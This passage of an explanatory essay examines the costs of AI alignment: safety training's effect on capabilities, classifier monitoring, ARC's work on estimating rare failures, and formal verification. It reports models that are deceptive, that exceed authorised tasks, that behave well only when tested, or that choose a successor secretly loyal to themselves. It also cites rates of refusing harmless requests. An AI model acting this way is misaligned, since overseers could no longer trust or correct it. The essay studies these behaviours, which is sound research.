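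But the training made the model worse at answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a story, and translating French into English. Mixing in some of the original training, with updates that made ordinary text from GPT-3's training data more probable, reduced the declines on every test and raised the story-ending score above GPT-3's. The model remained somewhat worse than GPT-3 at translation and at questions about a passage, but people liked its answers as much as they had without the mixing. Increasing the penalty for departing from the original model worked less well. It reduced the reward considerably, and the scores on the two question-answering tests never fully recovered.

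Reinforcement learning for the largest model, including the original training text mixed in, took 60 petaflop/s-days of extra computing, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second.) Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole development tax is several times higher, partly because it also counts researchers' time and human feedback.

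Ouyang and colleagues called this good news for human feedback as a low-tax method. They also admitted that the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, for example, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The low tax was therefore for making a model better at doing what its user asked, whether or not the request was good.

### A larger tax on reasoning models

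Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, became common in 2025. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected one of these models, s1.1-32B. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two sets of examples. In one set, each response is a brief, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, each response follows long reasoning. The reasoning score is the average of three mathematics and science tests, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

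| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Training the model on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's score by 30.91 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. The training took only ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so a method with almost no development tax can still have a severe performance tax.

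SafeChain lowered the model's test accuracy by 7.09 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before it was trained to reason. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to chance, because one of the three tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. The model's fall from 40% to 30% on that test amounts to three questions.

Two other reasoning models gave similar results when trained on short refusals, each losing about 15 points on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. With SafeChain, one of them, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because SafeChain's examples also came from an R1 model, so they resembled what the smaller model already produced. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points with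 SafeChain and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

The harm measure is also crude. One of the harmful questions Huang and colleagues use as an illustration is a request for a Spanish swear word. After training with SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. A refusal would have scored better for safety, though it is hard to see why the model's operator would want one.

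Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Results from three models of the same size and origin do not support so strong a conclusion, especially since a different choice of examples cut the tax on one of them from 31 points to 7. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several later attempts to reduce the tax, including shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult cases and rewards the model for responses that a program can check.

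### Why new training damages old abilities

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, a program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors on the current examples. It then changes the parameters in the direction that reduces those errors fastest. If all the examples are about safety, the gradient doesn't show whether the step also makes the model worse at arithmetic. The step may well do so, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

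Mixing in old examples, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, helps because errors on those examples push the parameters back. But the model then has to train on much more text. Sun and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs less computing. Their approach was to find the part of each safety step that does the damage and remove only that part.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and safety training would raise the first by 3 units and the second by 4. If only the first change would harm the model's general ability, the program can make just the second. For small steps, the safety improvement is proportional to the sum of the squared changes, so it falls from 3² + 4² = 25 to 4² = 16, which is 64% of the full improvement. Further steps can make up the rest.

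In a real model, a harmful direction usually involves many parameters at once. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the safety gradient g with

g′ = g − Σ over j of (g · u_j) u_j

where each u_j is a direction that affects general ability, and g · u_j is the amount of g that lies along it. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Sun and colleagues estimate them from gradients on a small set of general examples, and one to two hundred for each direction were enough in their tests. The method, called orthogonal gradient projection, recalculates the directions regularly because they shift as the model changes.

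They tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, using 10,000 safety examples. The table gives averages of their four safety tests, and calculates the tax from their six general tests. (Their own summary figure, "average gain", combines safety and general scores, so it doesn't measure the tax.)

| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: tax | Llama: safety | Llama: tax |
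|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | | 62.7 | |
| Safety examples only | 88.4 | 5.1 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| General examples mixed in | 73.7 | 2.9 | 69.2 | 1.3 |
| Gradient projection | 87.8 | 1.9 | 80.0 | 1.4 |

Projection removed more than 60% of the tax on Qwen and more than 75% on Llama, with almost no effect on safety. Mixing in general examples also reduced the tax, but it lost much of the safety improvement. Ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general examples 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection needed only 11% more text than ordinary training, while mixing in general examples needed more than six times as much.

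Projection depends on knowing which abilities to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected only a direction taken from examples of helpful answers, Qwen still lost much of its accuracy on short factual questions. Adding a direction for truthfulness restored that accuracy. Similarly, if a developer leaves translation out of the general examples, projection may do nothing to preserve it. The calculation also holds only for small steps.

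Kim and colleagues changed the training examples instead. They reasoned that some pairs of answers change the parameters a lot without teaching the model much about what people want. The model has little to learn from a pair if the original model already strongly prefers the right answer, and if it strongly prefers the wrong one, training has to reverse a deeply established preference. A large difference in length is also a problem, because the longer answer influences the update more even if it isn't much better or worse.

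To test this, they divided the pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. The group in which the original model had the weakest preferences caused a tax of 0.08 points, and the group in which it had the strongest caused 3.48. When they grouped the pairs by difference in length, the tax rose from 0.38 to 2.19. The tax showed no clear trend with the amount of vocabulary the pairs shared with the general tests, although they had expected pairs that shared more to interfere more with general abilities. Those pairs did teach the model less about people's preferences. Interference may still cause forgetting, but shared vocabulary predicts it poorly.

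Choosing the best 5% of the pairs on all three criteria reduced the tax on Llama from 5.35 points to 0.86. Its accuracy in recognising the preferred answer was 66.25%, slightly higher than after training on all the pairs. However, much of the reduction in the tax came from using less data. Choosing 5% at random reduced it to 2.09 points, almost three quarters of the improvement, although accuracy was only 64.80%. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama to be harmless instead of helpful, random selection reduced the tax nearly as much, to 1.08 points compared with 0.93 for careful selection. In that case, careful selection mainly helped the model learn more from the same number of examples.

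### Alignment from the beginning

If later training damages earlier abilities, developers might do better to include alignment in the original training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they added artificial documents, making up roughly 1% of the training data, in which AI systems face a tempting opportunity to misbehave and choose not to. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor loyal to the model's developers or one secretly loyal to the model itself.

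The model with ordinary training data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing text about AI from the ordinary training data only reduced the rate from 45% to 31%. The difference between the two models persisted after both had the same further training as assistants. When the prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the model with ordinary data and 9% for the model with the added documents.

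The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal tax. But the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model lost more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Adding the documents late in training produced a smaller tax. Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the artificial documents, and its average fell by only two points. After assistant training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout. Developers could therefore apply the method to a model they already have. But the smaller tax doesn't fit well with the idea that interference between stages of training explains the whole tax,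 because spreading the documents through training should then have produced a smaller tax than adding them late. Sun and colleagues don't claim that interference is the only cause. The two-point difference between the versions might also be chance, because each was trained only once, which took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip.

### A safeguard that became cheaper to run

Some safeguards add a second system to monitor the model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Their main alignment tax is the computing they use each time the model runs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7%. The version Anthropic announced in 2026 adds about 1%. For a company that spends $1 billion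 a year on running its models, the added cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

The new classifiers also refused fewer harmless requests, 0.05% during a month of real use. The first version had made the model refuse an additional 0.38%.

Part of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap classifier looks at everything and sends only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. The cost is

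total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of conversations that the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as running the model, the second costs 25%, and the first passes on 4% of conversations, the total is 0.1 + 0.04 × 25 = 1.1%. Because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, that stage can be oversensitive without annoying anyone.

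The first stage needs so little computing because it reuses the main model's internal calculations, whereas a separate classifier has to process the conversation from scratch. Those calculations already contain information about whether the content is harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe, a simple formula applied to those calculations, could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computing. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

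*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with an intermediate design that examined questions and answers together and needed more computing than the 2025 system. Compared with the 2025 system, the reduction is about 24-fold.

This is the clearest case so far of a large and rapid fall in an alignment tax on a commercial product, and it came from learning something about how the model works. But a classifier only makes one kind of harmful output less likely to reach a user, and doesn't change the model's goals. Its tax may be a poor guide to the tax on a model that can be trusted without one.

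### A delayed release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

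OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If it replaced the shelved GPT-6.1, the delay was about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. This is a rough estimate of the time-to-deployment tax, because it leaves out the alignment work OpenAI had already planned and may include time spent making the new model more capable. Leike's estimate of three months for GPT-3 included planned alignment work, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

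In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This shows that a leading company will sometimes accept an alignment tax in a competitive market.

### Would a system known to be aligned cost more?

All these figures measure the alignment tax for models that are only partly aligned, or whose alignment nobody has established. After alignment pretraining, the model that Tice and colleagues tested still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, down from 45%. That reduction came with a tax of four points, and the tax for reaching zero might be quite different.

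Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the tax could be much higher. Reducing harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8% lowered their model's reasoning score by 7 points, while reducing them to 0.8% lowered it by 31 points. The two results come from different training examples, so they don't show that the second half of the improvement must reduce reasoning more than the first. A better method might achieve both with little loss. But scaling up the tax measured for a partial improvement is not a reliable way to estimate the tax for a full one.

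Checking whether a model is aligned also adds to the alignment tax. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR described the evidence in Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

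If METR is right, Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, not because of the alignment tax the company has accepted so far. That protection will disappear as the models improve. Anthropic would then need stronger evidence of alignment than it has now, and no benchmark comparison measures the resources needed to produce that evidence.

Good evidence is hard to get because a model may behave well only in situations that resemble its training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this on older versions of Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas, its score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas had a wider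 effect, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

This is some reason to hope that the tax on better alignment need not be higher. If a developer can teach a principle that carries over to new situations, it doesn't have to train the model on each one separately. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents helped with questions they didn't cover, but these questions had the same two-choice format and came from the same AI model as the ones they did cover. In a harder test, alignment pretraining did not prevent the much broader misbehavior that can result from training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

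In December 2026, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore lose little on benchmarks because the training changed little about it. To distinguish this from successful alignment with little loss of capability, a developer needs to know how the model will behave in untested situations.

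## Replacing exhaustive testing with proof and explanation, 2022 to 2026

A developer could find out how a model behaves in every situation by running it on every possible input and looking for bad behaviour. Like perfect chess, this is an unbounded solution, and it works only if someone can recognise bad behaviour. Researchers have tried to get much of the same assurance with less computation by examining how a system works, either to estimate how often it will fail or to prove that it never will.

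### What testing costs

Even simple software has too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and the supercomputer LineShine would need about 5 trillion years to test them at one per calculation. Language models have far more possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens has about 10^122 possible prompts of just 26 tokens, more than the number of operations the universe can have performed.

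Developers therefore test on a random sample. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random trials all go well is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which means

n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at one cent per trial |
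|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | $30 billion |

A service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day even if only one request in a billion failed. That might be too often if the failure were an act of sabotage rather than something tolerable, like a bad recipe.

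The trials also provide evidence only about the kind of input sampled. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs rarely seen in training can become common later, especially if an attacker chooses them. A model might even look for signs that it is being tested and behave well only then, which more trials of the same kind would not reveal.

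### Multiplying instead of counting

Knowing something about a system's structure can replace a huge number of trials. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. (The center, known as ARC, is a nonprofit that Christiano founded.) Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

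10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18)

A tester who waited for a catastrophe would need about 10^18 trials to see one. Three million trials are enough to see each condition about once, which gives only a very rough estimate of its probability. With 300 million trials, the tester would see each condition about 100 times and could estimate each probability to within about 10%.

The estimate is right only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause produces all three, they always occur together, and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Counting how often each condition occurs on its own would not reveal this mistake. Someone has to look inside the system for a reason to think the conditions are or are not connected.

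Mathematicians reason in a similar way about questions they can't settle by proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, but mathematicians can estimate how common they are. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, about one n in 429 would begin a pair. But if n is prime it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 215. Since n isn't divisible by 3, n + 2 is more likely than an average number to be, which lowers the estimate to one in 286. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about one in 325, which agrees well with actual counts.

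In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that would treat quantities as independent until given an argument that they were connected, then revise its estimate. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, a heuristic argument can always be replaced by a better one. The estimator would start from arguments that somebody supplied, whereas logical induction tries every efficient way of finding patterns.

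Nobody yet knows how to build an estimator that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones, and this remains the main problem. For instance, someone might mention the connections that push an estimate down but leave out those that push it up.

### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested whether such ideas work on real models. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code. They then compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token that it almost never chose. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in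 ordinary sampling.

One approach was to search for inputs that produce the token. If the search makes the token 10,000 times more likely, each occurrence is counted as 1/10,000, so the estimate is still correct on average.

The other approach used the presumption of independence. Just before a model picks a token, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Wu and Hilton split this list into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from each run with the second part from every run. From 65,536 runs they got 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial states, and counted how many would produce the token. Sorting the states let them do this without checking every combination.

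Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but the search was more accurate than the combinations. This was disappointing because a search works only if it can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaved only when given a secret password would be just as hard to search.

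Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and learned more about how each method fails. The search often found no triggering input, so it returned an estimate of zero. The combinations tended to overestimate, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages, so it never has to estimate a very small probability directly. If one state in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on for nine thresholds, the probability is 10^(−9).

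When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the combinations on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The combinations could do better if underestimates were penalised much more. Penalising underestimates more may be the better standard for a safety check, though an estimate that is always too high will eventually block a harmless system.

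All these experiments concern a single token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton say the behaviour people worry about would probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Must there be an explanation?

ARC's programme assumes there is always some structure to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation. A trained neural network is also an outrageous coincidence in this sense, since it makes far fewer errors than a network with random parameters.

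The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none would be about 10^(−445), or about e^(−2^n) for general n. Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

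According to the conjecture, there is an efficient program V that takes a circuit and a hint, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

1. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of the form "no input makes this circuit do X" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. The 99% version lets V accept some circuits that don't have the property, so a hint that V accepts is good evidence that the circuit has the property, but not proof.

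Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, and ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, the center might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with one additional plausible assumption, implies much stronger versions.

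Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a hint exists, and finding the hint could be impossibly hard. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output on each input. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, it would be hopeless to look for the hint in the finished network. ARC therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

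### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC set a more concrete target, the "matching sampling principle". The principle is that every neural network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same computing. ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling in the worst case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have plenty of structure to exploit.

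The algorithm must never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0. The algorithm then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. ARC's algorithm would give 100/2^30, or about one in ten million, unless it had an explanation of why the output should be 1 elsewhere. This caution is appropriate for a network that might behave differently when it isn't being tested, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary one.

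People don't have to understand the explanation, because only the algorithm uses it. It could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. If finding it took as much computing as training the network, Alignment Research Center researchers would count that as an alignment tax of 100% and call it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". For a model that costs $1 billion to train, the tax would be another $1 billion. That doesn't include the computing needed to estimate the risk and retrain the model to reduce it. The principle also allows finding the explanation to take a constant multiple of the training computing, and a multiple of ten would make the tax 1,000%.

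The best results so far are for random networks. The ReLU, a unit used in many networks, shows where the saving comes from. It passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within about 1% by random sampling would take about 21,000 inputs.

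In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this to whole networks. Their algorithm describes the numbers in each layer by their averages and by how pairs of them vary together, and if necessary by three-way and four-way relationships. It calculates each layer's description from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network. They prove that for a fixed number of layers, a wide enough network and a small enough target error, this takes less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a simpler kind of unit than the ReLU, but they tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer.

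| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm, compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse, once the algorithm tracks four-way relationships |

It was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 random trials, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. It still beat every rival method on events almost 100 times rarer. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current program does less well when compared on running time, because it spends most of its time on steps that involve few of those operations.

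But a network with random parameters does nothing useful. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once training has changed the parameters. ARC has reported only partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a trained system and use it. He says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". He also writes that the center has only begun to think about realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and has no precise proposal for telling when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons.

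An outside mathematician who reviewed the programme in *ARC's research agenda*, after an unsuccessful application to work with the center, found the mathematics solid but the case for its effect on safety unclear. Christiano is more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, he announces his return as executive director to pursue what he calls an "ambitious bet". The work on random networks shows that using structure can outperform sampling by a wide margin, but it gives little indication of how much structure anyone can extract from a large language model.

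### Proof for every input

For ordinary software, a proof can sometimes give the same guarantee as exhaustive testing with far less work. Suppose a program stores ten values, numbered 0 to 9, and looks up the one that matches the last digit of its input. To confirm by testing that it never looks for an eleventh value, someone would have to try all 10^100 inputs of up to 100 digits. A proof needs only the fact that the last digit of any number is between 0 and 9.

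Formal verification does this for real programs, and a second program, called a proof checker, confirms each step. Rice's theorem implies that no method can do this for every program, but people can often find a proof for a particular one. Verification used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). It had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 to one. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler.

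In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a statement about all inputs and proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and each proof shows that for all of them the compiled program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

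Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. At the pace of the seL4 project, writing them would have taken 18,000 person-years. Claude's proofs may be much longer than an expert's, so the comparison may exaggerate the saving, but the saving must still be enormous. It didn't come from shorter proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

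### A proof of what?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Claude's no-crash proofs are of this limited kind. A library that ignored its input and did nothing would pass, and so would one that calculated the wrong answer without crashing. Zlib, a widely used compression format, has a published standard, so Claude was able to prove the stronger claim that the Linux kernel's version follows that standard.

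The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system, which may differ from the real ones. Working on the compiled program, as Claude did, at least removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

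AI can write specifications too, but checking them is harder than checking proofs. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, while a stricter scoring method accepted 81.3%. A proof checker can't settle such disagreements. In *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a programmer warns newcomers not to trust an AI-made proof just because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder so people can check that the AI proved what they asked for.

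The main obstacle for alignment is the specification. Wu and Hilton show that an exact one is easy to write. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 classifies the code as buggy. This is a precise mathematical property of the model's output, but a model proven to avoid it might only have learned to write bugs that GPT-4 misses. Nobody has an exact specification of "does what its operator wants" that avoids this problem. Verification may reduce the alignment tax sooner for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that limits which files it can open, because people can specify what that program should do.

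### Does anybody still need to understand?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because the checker will reject it and the system can try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. On this view, if proofs are easy to produce, people don't need to understand the program. They only need to trust a small checker and read the specification.

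Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 15 months. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and said that such proofs were now robust enough to build on. So people can rely on the proof, and even extend it, without reading it.

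But the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have understood it since the seventeenth century. They also had a proof, from the 1990s, for Claude to translate. Alignment has no such statement or proof. Somebody would have to understand what people want well enough to state it, and know what kind of argument could connect that statement to billions of parameters. ARC's plan doesn't need people to read the explanations, but it does need a great deal of human insight into what counts as an explanation.

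Writing proofs can also increase understanding. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language for proofs. A proof has to cover every odd case, such as an object that alters a dictionary while Python is searching it, but Python has no precise written definition and its manual gives little detail about such cases. By November 2026 the agents had finished about 16% of the program, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

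When proofs are easy to produce, people therefore don't have to understand why a program works, provided they already know what it should do. The CPython agents could test each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. A specification of alignment would have no such reference, so people would have to judge whether it was right.

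## Proved limits on how cheap alignment can be, up to 2026

A proof or an explanation reduces the computation needed to check a system only if the system has structure to exploit. Several theorems seem to show that the alignment tax has a minimum that no proof or explanation could lower, but they limit trained AI systems less than this suggests.

### No checker works for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it will never delete the customer database, although a checker can find out whether a program contains an if statement by reading its code.

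The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P in a sealed-off part of the computer and deletes the database if P finishes. A checker that was always right about Q could be used to determine whether P ever finishes, which no program can do for every P.

But a checker can still be useful if it answers "can't tell" for some programs, and a company can refuse to run those programs. Engineers can then write programs that the checker can analyze, for example by using only loops that count to a fixed limit. The seL4 team built an operating-system core that it could prove correct. The tax is the extra work of building software this way, plus the loss of any safe and useful programs that the checker rejects. Rice's theorem doesn't determine the size of either.

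This reply helps less with trained models, because nobody chooses a neural network's parameters to make a proof easy. But Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a network, because the pass always finishes. Testing every prompt of a given length is possible in principle, though it would take far too long. The theorem becomes relevant again when a model can write programs and run them without a time limit.

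### How long it takes to agree

Other results concern how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree about what is good. These results build on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they start with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior), update them perfectly, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Under these conditions their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends this to people who have only approximate common knowledge, and proves a limit on how far apart their estimates can be.

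For example, suppose a prize is in one of four boxes, each equally likely, and Alice and Bob want to estimate the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. Alice knows whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. Bob knows only whether it is in box 4. The prize is actually in box 1.

1. Alice says 1/2. She would have said this in any case, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says 1/3, which tells Alice that the prize isn't in box 4.
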